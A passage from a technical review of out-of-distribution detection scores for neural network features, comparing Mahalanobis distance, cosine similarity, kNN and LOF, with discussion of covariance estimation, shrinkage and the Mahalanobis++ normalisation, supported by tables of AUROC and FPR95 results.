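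Rajasekaran and colleagues report that the combination misclassified 39 of 500 test images of scanned documents, compared with 79 for kNN. But part of the improvement may come from the extra features, since the extreme values come from every depth of the network and restore some of the magnitude information that scaling to length one removes. The experiments don't separate that effect from that of combining a parametric score with a non-parametric one.

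## How much data and computation each score needs

A ResNet-50 computes 2,048 features per image, so each class mean requires estimating 2,048 numbers. The tied covariance matrix, which all classes share, requires estimating 2,098,176: one variance per feature and one covariance per pair of features. The cosine score uses only the class means, while the Mahalanobis score also uses the inverse of the covariance matrix. With few training images, that inverse can be very inaccurate or may not exist.

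### Too few images to invert the covariance

Suppose a class had only two training images, at (4, 3) and (6, 3). Its mean is (5, 3) and its covariance matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second feature has zero variance, so this matrix has no inverse, and computing a Mahalanobis distance would mean dividing by zero.

The same thing happens whenever a class has fewer images than features. The deviations of $N$ images from their mean add up to zero, so they span at most $N-1$ directions, and the measured variance in every other direction is zero. An ImageNet class has about 1,280 images, so with 2,048 features, its own covariance matrix would have zero variance in at least 769 directions. A common workaround is to use the pseudoinverse, which makes the detector ignore any deviation along those directions, however large.

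With more images than features, the covariance matrix usually has an inverse, but the estimate can still be poor. Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, explain that the largest estimated eigenvalues tend to be too large and the smallest too small. Errors in the small ones matter most because Mahalanobis distance weights each direction by one divided by its variance. Underestimating a variance of 10 by 0.01 barely changes the weight, but underestimating a variance of 0.02 by the same amount doubles it from 50 to 100.

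The size of these errors depends on the number of features $d$ relative to the number of images $n$. When the true variance is one in every direction, the estimated variances spread out between $(1-\sqrt{d/n})^2$ and $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$. For 2,048 features this gives:

| Images used for one covariance | Estimated variances | Separation left |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (one CIFAR-10 class) | 0.13 to 2.69 | 77% |
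| 50,000 (all of CIFAR-10) | 0.64 to 1.45 | 98% |
| 1.28 million (all of ImageNet) | 0.92 to 1.08 | 99.9% |

The last column shows how much of the separation between ID and OOD inputs remains after estimation error. For Gaussian features, this error multiplies the average gap between their squared distances by about $1/(1-d/n)$ and the random scatter of those distances by about $1/(1-d/n)^{3/2}$. The gap measured in standard deviations is therefore multiplied by $\sqrt{1-d/n}$, which reaches zero when the number of images equals the number of features. Real features aren't exactly Gaussian, so the percentages are approximate.

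### Local density as an alternative

Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2021), in *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis*, blamed the method's failures on having too little data for the number of features. They pointed to networks with 1,024 to 2,048 features and only 1,000 to 2,000 images per class. The same three researchers extended the paper's main simulation and repeated much of its argument in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc, 2022), so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

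One alternative is the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density of training features around an input with the density around its nearest neighbours. A value near 1 is normal, and a higher value suggests that the input is out-of-distribution. Like the kNN score, LOF requires storing the training features but not fitting a covariance.

In the 2021 simulation, with 1,000 features and 1,000 training points in each of two classes, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of about 50%, compared with over 80% for LOF. The 2022 version used a tied covariance and 2,000 features, and the result was the same. The formula predicts this failure, because the two classes together have 2,000 training points, exactly as many as there are features. With 10,000 points per class, the Mahalanobis score came much closer to LOF.

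The simulation also favours LOF because all the features were independent and had equal variance. Euclidean distance was therefore already the right measure, and LOF used it without estimating anything. In a variation where 1,000 features were correlated in the ID data but not in the OOD data, the researchers' measure of separation between ID and OOD data rose from 95 to 1,278. This suggests that estimating a covariance can be well worth doing, even if the estimate is imperfect.

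(That measure needs care, since it is a test statistic that grows with the number of test points. It rose from 39 to 154 when the simulation went from 5,000 to 50,000 points, but the test set apparently grew along with the training set. Converted to AUROC, the improvement is only from about 71% to 75%.)

On real networks, the advantage of LOF was smaller. In the 2021 tests, which combined several layers, LOF raised the AUROC from 90.5% to 92.4% for a CIFAR-10 network with CIFAR-100 as OOD data. A version that used cosine distance within each class reached 93.2%. In the other seven comparisons, ordinary LOF and Mahalanobis distance were within 0.6 points of each other. The cosine version was up to 2.7 points worse than Mahalanobis distance.

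The 2022 paper compared several covariances on last-layer features. The AUROC values were:

| Distance | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, house numbers | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 93.0% | 87.4% | 75.2% | 73.3% |
| Diagonal covariance per class | 86.6% | 86.3% | 85.9% | 69.8% |
| Full covariance per class | 89.3% | 85.9% | 81.3% | 69.4% |
| Tied covariance | 91.1% | 78.2% | 81.8% | 65.7% |
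| LOF | 93.0% | 87.2% | 83.5% | 73.4% |

The tied covariance did worse than the separate ones on both near-OOD tests, by 7.7 and 3.7 points, even though it uses ten times as many images as each separate covariance on CIFAR-10 and a hundred times as many on CIFAR-100. Lack of data is therefore probably not the main problem.

Another measurement in the same paper suggests that tying the covariances fixed the estimation problem. With separate covariances on CIFAR-10, test images lay farther from their class means than training images did, by an average of 40.1 standard errors. Tying reduced this to 8.8, about the same as for Euclidean distance (8.9), which has no covariance to estimate. If so, the tied score's weak results must come mostly from something else, such as classes with different spreads or features that aren't Gaussian.

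### What each remedy assumes

Tying the covariance assumes that all classes have the same spread. In *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025) generalise the relative Mahalanobis score with hierarchical priors, which let classes differ while still sharing information. They report that this helps most when classes have different covariances and few examples each.

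Shrinkage mixes the estimated covariance with a much simpler matrix:

$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\bar\lambda I$$

Here $\bar\lambda$ is the average eigenvalue, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Each eigenvalue moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the average, and the eigenvectors stay the same. With an average of 1 and $\alpha = 0.1$, an eigenvalue of 0.01 becomes 0.109, so the weight of that direction falls from 100 to about 9. Even a small $\alpha$ makes the matrix invertible. But shrinkage also reduces the weight of low-variance directions whose variance was estimated correctly, including any that help detect OOD inputs.

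At $\alpha = 1$, the Mahalanobis distance reduces to Euclidean distance. If the features and class means all have length one, this ranks inputs the same way as the cosine score. In that case, changing the amount of shrinkage moves the score between Mahalanobis and cosine, and the best setting depends partly on how much data there is.

Ledoit and Wolf (2004) give a formula for choosing $\alpha$ from the training data alone. It minimises the expected squared error of the covariance matrix, which may not give the best detector. In *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices* (2012), they note that a single $\alpha$ hardly helps when data are plentiful or the true eigenvalues are very unequal. They instead adjust each eigenvalue separately, and get markedly better results by estimating the inverse directly.

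A third remedy is to keep only the directions with the most variance. In *ReMaD*, Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) keep enough eigenvectors of the tied covariance to account for 95% or 99% of the variance, depending on how quickly the eigenvalues fall off. They tested this score on three versions of CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, without fine-tuning the network. With ImageNet as ID data, the score's average AUROC on far-OOD data was 87.9%, compared with 81.9% for the full Mahalanobis score and 64.4% for Euclidean distance. On near-OOD data it was 71.8%, compared with 69.5% for the full score.

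These gains probably came from discarding directions that were mostly noise for these networks. Better estimation is a less likely reason, because ImageNet has well over a thousand images for each of CLIP's 512 to 768 features. But Janiak and colleagues found a network whose narrow directions carried most of the signal, which truncation would discard.

A diagonal covariance keeps each feature's variance and sets all the covariances to zero. This leaves only 2,048 numbers to estimate, but it ignores correlations between features. In the earlier two-feature example, the inputs at (6.5, 4) and (6.5, 2) had squared Mahalanobis distances of 0.5 and 18.5 from the class mean. With a diagonal covariance, both distances are 1.5²/5 + 1²/2 = 0.95, so the score no longer shows which input fits the class better. In the table above, the diagonal version was the best of the five on one test and the worst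 on another.

### A handful of examples per class

Lee and colleagues reported that their full detector worked well with small training sets. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) found the opposite for last-layer features. The Mahalanobis score beat ODIN on 12 of 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets with all the training data, but on only 3 with 10% of the data. A score based on the average squared Euclidean distance to a class's training images beat Mahalanobis distance on 4 pairs with all the data and on 10 pairs with 10% of it.

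Tajwar and colleagues blame the covariance estimate, but that may not be the main cause. Their ResNet-34 has 512 features, and a tenth of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, so the formula above predicts a loss of only about 5%. They also trained the network itself on less data, which could have made all its features worse.

In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) fine-tuned a text network with 768 features on five example requests per intent, then varied only the number of requests used to compute the covariance. The AUROC rose from 85.0% with 60 requests to 98.9% with about 30,000, so the lower score was due to the covariance estimate and not the features. Most of the improvement came by 400 requests, although 400 is too few to make the covariance matrix invertible.

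Nobody with five examples per intent has 30,000 requests to spare, so the practical question is how far the remedies go. These are the AUROC values with five examples per intent:

| Data | Intents | Pseudoinverse | Diagonal | Shrinkage, α = 0.1 | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, coarse | 3 | 71.4% | 94.8% | 94.9% | 93.0% |
| SNIPS | 5 | 76.6% | 90.5% | 90.2% | 89.3% |
| ROSTD | 12 | 85.1% | 93.9% | 94.4% | 92.1% |
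| CLINC | 150 | 94.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% | 94.1% |

Both remedies helped greatly on the first three datasets, where the covariance was estimated from 15 to 60 requests. They made little difference with CLINC's 750 requests, and with ten examples per intent, no other score beat the uncorrected one. The diagonal matrix did about as well as shrinkage, so the correlations between features added almost nothing with this little data.

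Talur and colleagues did not test a cosine score, and direct comparisons of the two scores with a few examples per class seem to be missing from the literature. Theory favours cosine similarity. Let $m$ be the length of the true class mean and $V$ the total variance of the class over all features. In high dimensions, the cosine between the true mean and the average of $N$ examples is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + V/(N m^2)}}$$

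If $V = m^2$, this is 0.91 with five examples and 0.9995 with a thousand. The error in the estimated mean is also nearly perpendicular to most new inputs, so it lowers their cosines by similar factors and mostly preserves the ranking. (*Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, from 2026, derives a bound on the error of approximate class centres for a family of detectors that includes Class Typical Matching.)

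With CLIP, a similarity score can be computed without training images, by comparing an image with the network's encoding of each class name. This is an advantage only if the network has learned to match those names to the right images. *SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) compared such a score with a regularised Mahalanobis score. The name-based score did better on everyday photographs, with an average AUROC of 98.1% against 95.4%. On one set of tissue images, its AUROC was 31.2%, far worse than guessing, while the Mahalanobis score had 79.6%.

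### Storage and computing time

The following figures are for ImageNet with 2,048 features, at four bytes per number:

| Score | Storage | Multiplications per input |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, class means | 8 MB | 2 million |
| Mahalanobis, tied covariance | 25 MB | 6 million |
| Mahalanobis, covariance per class | 16.8 GB | 4.2 billion |
| kNN, every training feature | 10.5 GB | 2.6 billion |

The tied Mahalanobis score stores the same 8 MB of means plus 17 MB for the covariance. It needs little computation per input only if the detector whitens the input once, with about 4 million multiplications, and then measures Euclidean distances to whitened class means. Applying the inverse covariance separately for each class would take about 4.2 billion multiplications.

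Running a ResNet-50 on one image takes roughly 4 billion multiplications. The cosine and tied Mahalanobis scores add less than 0.2% to that, while an exhaustive kNN search adds more than 50%. Approximate search can reduce the kNN computation considerably, but the stored features take up just as much memory unless they are compressed or some are discarded.

Fitting any of these scores takes little computation. Each needs one pass of the training images through the network, and calculating the covariance adds about 0.1% to the computation for that pass.

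### Adding a class

Adding a class to the cosine detector requires averaging its feature vectors and storing the result, which takes 8 KB. The existing means don't change. Since the score is a maximum over classes, an extra class can't lower it, so the old threshold still accepts every ID input it accepted before, but it may also accept more OOD inputs. The kNN detector is just as easy to extend, but a typical ImageNet class adds about 10 MB of features.

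The Mahalanobis detector needs a new mean and usually a new covariance. Lee and colleagues update it from $C$ classes to $C+1$ with

$$\Sigma \leftarrow \frac{C}{C+1}\,\Sigma + \frac{1}{C+1}\,\Sigma_{C+1}$$

where $\Sigma_{C+1}$ is the covariance of the new class alone. This requires no old images, but it gives every class equal weight, so a class with ten images influences the result as much as one with a thousand. Weighting by the number of images avoids this and matches the original definition of the tied covariance. With either update, the detector has to invert the matrix again, and the distances to all the old classes change too, so it also needs a new threshold.

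## Feature norms, the Gaussian assumption and normalisation

ImageNet has enough images to estimate a tied covariance accurately, yet the Mahalanobis score works far better on some ImageNet networks than on others. On NINCO, the hand-checked OOD set, Müller and Hein measured an FPR95 of 31.3% with a vision transformer (ViT) that is 84.5% accurate on ImageNet, and 58.2% with SwinV2-B, although it is more accurate (87.1%). They traced much of the difference to feature norms, which vary more in SwinV2-B than they would under a Gaussian model. Scaling every feature vector to length one before fitting the means and covariance lowered SwinV2-B's FPR95 to 31.3% as well.

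### How long Gaussian feature vectors should be

In high dimensions, vectors drawn from a single Gaussian usually have nearly the same length. The squared norm adds up contributions from many directions, and the random highs and lows mostly cancel. Take a class with mean $\mu$ and covariance eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and let $\mu_i$ be the component of the mean along the $i$-th eigenvector. The squared norm then has

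$$\text{mean } \|\mu\|^2+\sum_i\lambda_i \qquad\text{and variance } \sum_i\left(2\lambda_i^2+4\mu_i^2\lambda_i\right)$$

With 1,024 features with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared norm averages 1,024 and has a standard deviation of 45. The norm is about 32 and typically varies by 0.7, or 2%.

Norms vary more when a few directions hold most of the variance, so 2% isn't a fair benchmark for a real network. To get a fairer one, Müller and Hein drew artificial features for each class from a Gaussian with SwinV2-B's class mean and tied covariance, then compared their norms with those of the real training features. The simulated norms stayed close to their average, while the real norms varied much more, both within and between classes. The distribution of real norms also had heavy tails, meaning many more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce.

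They also compared the features themselves, after subtracting the class means, with a Gaussian of the same variance along three directions. SwinV2-B and DeiT3, another transformer, again had heavy tails. The ViT on which the Mahalanobis score worked well was close to Gaussian in both tests. It was trained with augreg, a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation.

### Classes with different spreads

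The tied covariance adds a second assumption, that all classes have the same spread. To test it, Müller and Hein measured how far the variance of each class departs from the shared variance. Whitening with the tied covariance $\Sigma$ gives the pooled data a variance of one in every direction. If class $c$ has covariance $\Sigma_c$, its own variance in a direction $u$ is then $1+u^\top A_c u$, where

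$$A_c=\Sigma^{-1/2}(\Sigma_c-\Sigma)\Sigma^{-1/2}$$

The measure is the average of $(u^\top A_c u)^2$ over all directions, which works out as

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(A_c^2)+\mathrm{tr}(A_c)^2}{D(D+2)}$$

with $D$ the number of features and tr the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The last step is to average over classes. A value of zero means that every class matches the tied covariance.

Suppose two classes are equally common, and the feature vectors of the second are twice as long and twice as spread out as those of the first. If the first class has a variance of 1 in every direction, the second has a variance of 4 and the tied variance is 2.5. The class variances are 0.4 and 1.6 times the tied variance. Both ratios differ from 1 by 0.6, so the measure is 0.6² = 0.36. The tied covariance is too wide for the first class, so the detector accepts OOD inputs near it, and too narrow for the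 second, so the detector rejects familiar images. Dividing every vector by its length would make the two spreads equal.

SwinV2-B scored 0.26, which means its class variances are typically off by about 51%. DeiT3-B scored 0.24 and the augreg ViT only 0.05. Sampling error can't explain the high values, because it would add only around 0.002 for Gaussian features with about 1,280 images per class.

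### Why short vectors pass as familiar

For SwinV2-B, the Mahalanobis distance rose with the feature norm for both ID and OOD images. Müller and Hein tested this by multiplying the feature vectors of the NINCO images by a constant $\alpha$ while leaving the ImageNet features unchanged. Doubling the OOD vectors reduced FPR95 to zero. Halving them raised it to about 100%, so the detector accepted almost every OOD image as ID. The same happened for smaller values of $\alpha$, even at $\alpha=0$, where every OOD vector is the zero vector. A cosine score would have stayed the same for any $\alpha$ above zero.

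It seems odd that a detector built around class means should accept the zero vector. The reason is that most of a typical squared distance comes from ordinary variation added up over many directions, and this variation shrinks along with the vector. The deviation of the scaled vector from a class mean is

$$\alpha z-\mu_c = \alpha(z-\mu_c)-(1-\alpha)\mu_c$$

If the two parts are uncorrelated after whitening, the squared distance becomes roughly

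$$d_c^2(\alpha z)\approx \alpha^2 d_c^2(z)+(1-\alpha)^2\,\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

Suppose there are 1,024 Gaussian features and the threshold is set at a squared distance of about 1,100, which 95% of familiar images fall below. Let the last factor, the squared distance from the class mean to the zero vector, be 400. An OOD image at a squared distance of 1,500 is rejected. Halving the length of its feature vector reduces the squared distance to about 375 + 100 = 475, well inside the threshold, and shrinking the vector to zero reduces it to 400. Doubling the original length increases the squared distance to about 6,400.

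In many of the networks that Müller and Hein examined, the natural OOD images in NINCO had larger norms than ImageNet images, which contradicts the assumption behind detectors that treat a small norm as a sign of unfamiliarity. Larger norms should, if anything, help the raw Mahalanobis score, so the harm probably comes from how widely the norms vary. Familiar images with long vectors have large distances, which raises the threshold and lets OOD images with short vectors pass.

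### Mahalanobis++

The remedy adds one step. Mahalanobis++ replaces each feature vector $z$ with

$$\hat z=\frac{z}{\|z\|}$$

and then computes the class means and tied covariance again from the scaled training features. New inputs get the same scaling, and the rest of the Mahalanobis formula is unchanged. The method takes from cosine similarity its disregard of the norm and keeps the covariance.

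Earlier detectors, such as that of Sehwag and colleagues, also computed Mahalanobis distance on unit-length features, but they used networks trained with normalised features. Müller and Hein normalised the features of networks trained in the ordinary way, where it is less obvious that discarding the norm should help.

Unit-length features can't be exactly Gaussian, since they all lie on a sphere. But a high-dimensional Gaussian has nearly constant norm anyway, so this is a smaller violation than the heavy tails. In the tests on individual directions, scaling brought the features of SwinV2-B and DeiT3 closer to a Gaussian. It also made the class variances more alike in every network measured except the augreg ViT:

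| Network | Variance mismatch, raw | Variance mismatch, unit length | NINCO FPR95, raw | NINCO FPR95, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 52.5% | 38.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 30.3% | 22.4% |
| ViT-B, CLIP pretraining | 0.17 | 0.08 | 57.2% | 35.8% |
| ViT-B, miil recipe | 0.12 | 0.09 | 56.2% | 35.4% |
| ViT-B, augreg recipe | 0.05 | 0.05 | 31.3% | 35.7% |

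A drop in the mismatch goes with better detection within a network, but the relationship is weaker across networks. ConvNeXtV2-B, a convolutional network, had nearly the same mismatch as DeiT3-B but a much lower FPR95, while the miil ViT had a small mismatch and a high FPR95. Unequal class variances are therefore only part of the explanation.

If the covariance fits all classes equally well, the 5% of familiar images that the detector rejects should be spread evenly over the classes. With raw SwinV2-B features, the rejected images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes, and with unit-length features they came from 728. Random rejection would have drawn from roughly 900 classes, so normalisation removed only some of the imbalance.

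### Results on 44 ImageNet networks

Müller and Hein tested 44 public networks on OpenOOD's five ImageNet sets. These are the average FPR95 values:

| Score | All five sets | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 52.7% | 65.6% | 44.0% |
| kNN, unit-length features | 48.9% | 69.5% | 35.1% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 62.7% | 28.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 62.5% | 29.1% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 52.9% | 23.0% |
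| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 58.8% | 30.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, unit length | 38.9% | 53.3% | 29.3% |

(ViM combines the logits with the length of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training data.)

Normalisation improved the Mahalanobis score on 41 of the 44 networks, and Mahalanobis++ was the best method tested on 30 of them. The average gain was 7.6 points, partly because FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5% on a ResNet-50 with contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together. Without that network, the average gain is about 6.6 points.

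Sun and colleagues probably compared kNN with a Mahalanobis score that didn't use class-wise means. With one mean per class and unit-length features, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 44.5% on the contrastive ResNet-50, compared with 47.0% for kNN. This version, Mahalanobis++, also beat kNN on each of the other 43 networks. The poor earlier results for Mahalanobis distance therefore don't show that a Gaussian model is unsuitable for a thousand classes.

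A more flexible Gaussian model does not necessarily do better either. A Gaussian mixture fitted to unit-length features averaged 56.3%, much worse than the tied covariance.

When the features had length one, subtracting the background Gaussian, as the relative score does, made almost no difference on near-OOD data and worsened results by 6.3 points on far-OOD data.

### The three networks that got worse

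Two of the three exceptions are augreg ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. Normalisation raised the average FPR95 from 25.7% to 28.3% for the base-size network and from 21.0% to 23.9% for the large one. Both networks' raw feature norms vary little and are unrelated to the Mahalanobis score, and their features are already close to Gaussian. Normalisation therefore has little to correct, and it discards any useful information in the norm.

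Müller and Hein don't know why the augreg recipe has this effect, but one comparison shows that fine-tuning matters. The augreg2 network starts from the same pretrained weights but is fine-tuned on ImageNet with a different learning rate and different augmentations. Its classification accuracy is slightly higher, at 85.1%, but its feature norms vary widely. On NINCO, the raw Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 69.8% with augreg2, compared with 31.3% with the original network. Normalisation lowered the augreg2 figure to 45.9%.

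The third exception is an ordinary ResNet-50, whose average FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. Its FPR95 fell from 75.5% to 65.4% on near-OOD data but rose from 32.2% to 43.0% on far-OOD data. A ResNet-101 showed the same pattern, although its overall average still improved. For these networks, the norm seems to help detect images that are plainly different from the training images and to hinder detection of similar ones.

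### Mahalanobis++ against cosine similarity

The most direct comparison of the two approaches covers all 44 networks, with NINCO as OOD data. Müller and Hein's cosine score has the usual form, the largest cosine over all classes, but it compares the input with an "embedding vector" for each class. They don't specify how they obtained these vectors. Class means are the most likely reading, because Bitterwolf and colleagues, a team that included both authors, had used class means in a similar score. The comparison also includes a separate score for the classifier's weight vectors, called softmax-scaled cosine (SSC):

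$$\max_c \frac{e^{t\cos(w_c,z)}}{\sum_k e^{t\cos(w_k,z)}}$$

The original SSC learns the constant $t$ during training. Müller and Hein set it to 1 because their networks were already trained. With 1,000 classes, the largest probability can then never exceed 0.7%, and the score depends on the cosines with all the classes, not just the largest cosine. The score therefore does not test weight vectors in isolation.

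The table gives FPR95 on NINCO for a selection of networks and the average over all 44:

| Network | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Cosine | kNN | SSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 58.2% | 31.3% | 45.9% | 57.2% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 34.6% | 18.4% | 27.0% | 38.7% | 39.2% |
| ViT-B, augreg | 31.3% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 67.7% | 54.0% |
| ViT-L, augreg | 24.2% | 28.9% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 48.2% |
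| ViT, SigLIP pretraining | 36.4% | 27.4% | 29.0% | 36.3% | 35.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 69.9% | 61.0% | 64.0% | 83.7% | 88.2% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive | 98.3% | 59.6% | 58.9% | 65.8% | 74.1% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 67.5% | 59.9% | 58.8% | 60.9% | 68.7% |
| Average of all 44 | 53.8% | 42.9% | 53.1% | 61.5% | 60.1% |

Raw Mahalanobis distance and cosine similarity perform almost equally well on average, and cosine similarity did better on 25 of the 44 networks. They are this close because two effects nearly cancel. Removing the norm while keeping the covariance improves the average by 10.9 points. Then removing the covariance as well, which is roughly the step from Mahalanobis++ to cosine similarity, worsens it by 10.2 points. Therefore, when cosine similarity beats raw Mahalanobis distance, it is mostly because it ignores the norm, and its lack of a covariance makes it less accurate.

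The cosine score beat Mahalanobis++ on only two networks, EfficientNetV2-S and the contrastive ResNet-50, by about a point each. The covariance mattered most for the augreg ViTs, where cosine was 18 to 21 points worse than Mahalanobis++ on the two in the table. With SigLIP, which pretrains on images and captions, cosine was only 1.6 points worse.

Cosine similarity also beat kNN on all 44 networks, by 8.4 points on average, even though both ignore the norm and kNN stores every training feature rather than one vector per class. The kNN score used the 1,000 neighbours that Sun and colleagues recommend for ImageNet, and a different number might have worked better.

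All these figures come from one near-OOD dataset. The covariance for each network was estimated from more than a million training images, so the figures may not carry over to small training sets.

### Blank and noisy images

A single-coloured image should be easy to recognise as OOD, and a camera can produce one if it fails or something covers the lens. Bitterwolf and colleagues built 17 sets of 400 such synthetic images and counted a detector as failing a test if it accepted more than 10% of the images in a set. With a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the raw Mahalanobis score accepted every black, white and grey image, and the cosine score accepted none. The raw Mahalanobis score failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks, compared with 7 for cosine.

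Müller and Hein attribute the failures to short feature vectors. An image with little variation produces little activity in the network and therefore a short feature vector, which for many networks means a small Mahalanobis distance. Across the 39 networks for which they list results, normalisation reduced the average number of failed tests from 9.1 to 3.3 out of 17 and raised the number of networks with no failures from 4 to 19. SwinV2-B went from ten failures to none.

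Several networks, most of them trained only on the standard ImageNet, still failed many tests after normalisation. ConvNeXt-B went from 16 failures to 15, and DeiT3-B from 14 to 15. Normalisation gives every vector length one, so short vectors can't be the cause. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that the cosine score passed six of seven selected tests on what appears to be the same ConvNeXt, so the failures that remain after normalisation probably come from the covariance.

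Cosine similarity may therefore still be the safer choice for images of this kind. Mahalanobis++ failed two or more tests on 17 of 39 networks (44%), compared with 7 of 26 (27%) for cosine similarity, though the two lists contain different networks.

### Smaller datasets

On CIFAR-100, Müller and Hein tested eight networks against six OOD sets. Normalisation lowered the average FPR95 of the Mahalanobis score from 52.5% to 44.1%, with improvements on all eight networks. The average for kNN was 50.9%. Müller and Hein describe the differences as smaller than on ImageNet, but the average gain of 8.4 points is slightly larger than the 7.6 points on ImageNet.

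The gains varied with the network. For SwinV2-S, FPR95 fell from 40.1% to 26.0%. For a ResNet-34, it fell only from 76.6% to 74.5%, which matched kNN. The relative Mahalanobis score did not improve on average.

On CIFAR-10, normalisation reduced the Mahalanobis score's average FPR95 over five networks from 33.8% to 24.5%. The reduction was much larger for two further networks with contrastive training, from 81.8% to 18.6% with the ResNet-50 and from 78.7% to 17.6% with the ResNet-34.

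### Partial normalisation

Since full normalisation helps most networks and hurts a few, an intermediate setting might suit some of them better. Janiak and colleagues divide each feature vector by a power of its norm:

$$\phi_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{\|z\|^\beta}$$

The new norm is $\|z\|^{1-\beta}$, and the direction stays the same. Setting $\beta=0$ gives the raw Mahalanobis score, and $\beta=1$ gives Mahalanobis++. As before, the means and covariance must be refitted on the rescaled features.

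Take two vectors with norms of 10 and 20. With $\beta=0.5$ the norms become 3.2 and 4.5, so the second vector is 1.4 times as long as the first instead of twice as long. With $\beta=-1$ they become 100 and 400, so the second is four times as long. With $\beta=2$ they become 0.1 and 0.05, so the second is half as long. Only the ratio matters, because the new covariance cancels any scaling that all vectors share.

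Janiak and colleagues tried 17 values of $\beta$ between −2 and 2. The best value varied widely with the network and the OOD data, so no single value works everywhere. Finding the best value this way also requires OOD examples.

### Choosing β from familiar images

Their alternative is to choose $\beta$ from two properties of the ID features. The first is the local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data spread out around a typical point. If points fill a plane evenly, doubling the radius around one of them takes in four times as many neighbours, and in $m$ dimensions it takes in $2^m$ times as many. The dimension can therefore be estimated from how quickly the distances to the neighbours grow. If $r_j$ is the distance to the $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is

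$$m=-\left[\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1}$$

Janiak and colleagues use $k=50$ and average over held-out training images. In a plane, $r_j/r_k$ is about $\sqrt{j/k}$ and the logarithms average about −0.5, so the formula gives about 2, the plane's dimension. A high value means the nearest neighbours are almost as far away as the fiftieth.

The second property is how unevenly the variance within classes is spread over directions. They sort the eigenvalues of the tied covariance from largest to smallest and fit a straight line with slope $s$ to their logarithms in that order. If $s=-0.01$, each direction has about 1% less variance than the one before, so over 768 directions the largest variance is about 2,100 times the smallest.

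For each $\beta$, the product of the two is

$$P(\beta)=m(\beta)\,|s(\beta)|$$

$P$ usually rises to a peak and then falls as $\beta$ increases, though for some networks it dips instead. The rule for choosing $\beta$ uses no OOD images. It averages the values of $P$ at the two ends of the range and selects the interior $\beta$ whose $P$ is farthest from that average. If $P$ were 3, 5, 8, 6 and 4 at $\beta=-2,-1,0,1,2$, the average of the ends would be 3.5 and the rule would select $\beta=0$.

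The justification for the rule is weaker than its results might suggest. Janiak and colleagues found that a lower $P$ goes with better detection when comparing different networks with raw features, but within one network the rule usually selects the highest interior value. They acknowledge that the pattern across networks need not hold within one, but the product then has no consistent meaning.

They offer a further explanation based on how much the Mahalanobis distance varies among familiar images. Any squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared Euclidean length of the deviation from the mean, multiplied by a factor that depends only on its direction:

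$$d^2=\|\delta\|^2\sum_i\frac{p_i}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $\delta$ is the deviation and $p_i$ is the share of its squared length along eigenvector $i$. Changing $\beta$ affects both factors, and the variance of $\log d^2$ over familiar images measures the combined effect. Janiak and colleagues call this variance "instability". They approximated it for each network with a formula that uses $m$, $s$ and the curvature of the eigenvalue plot.

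The approximation followed the true curve only moderately well, with a median rank correlation of 0.54 (1 would be perfect agreement) and large differences between networks. Low instability also doesn't guarantee good detection, because a score that gave every input the same value would have no instability but detect nothing.

### What the choice of β adds

In practice the selected $\beta$ gave small improvements on average. These are the FPR95 values for the Mahalanobis score:

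| Networks and OOD data | Raw (β = 0) | Unit length (β = 1) | Selected β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 networks, five OpenOOD sets | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |
| 21 networks, five OpenOOD sets | 40.4% | 37.6% | 37.2% |
| 21 networks, NINCO | 46.5% | 45.0% | 44.5% |

The 12 networks are all transformers trained or fine-tuned on the standard ImageNet, and are part of the larger group of 21. Most of the gain for the larger group comes from full normalisation, and selecting $\beta$ adds 0.4 points. The selected $\beta$ beat both fixed settings on 10 of the 21 networks.

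The largest benefit was for an EVA-02 transformer without ImageNet fine-tuning, where FPR95 fell from 53.4% with raw features to 44.6% at unit length and 40.6% with the selected $\beta$. For a large, fine-tuned EVA-02, FPR95 rose from 37.0% with raw features to 37.8% at unit length and 40.2% with the selected $\beta$.

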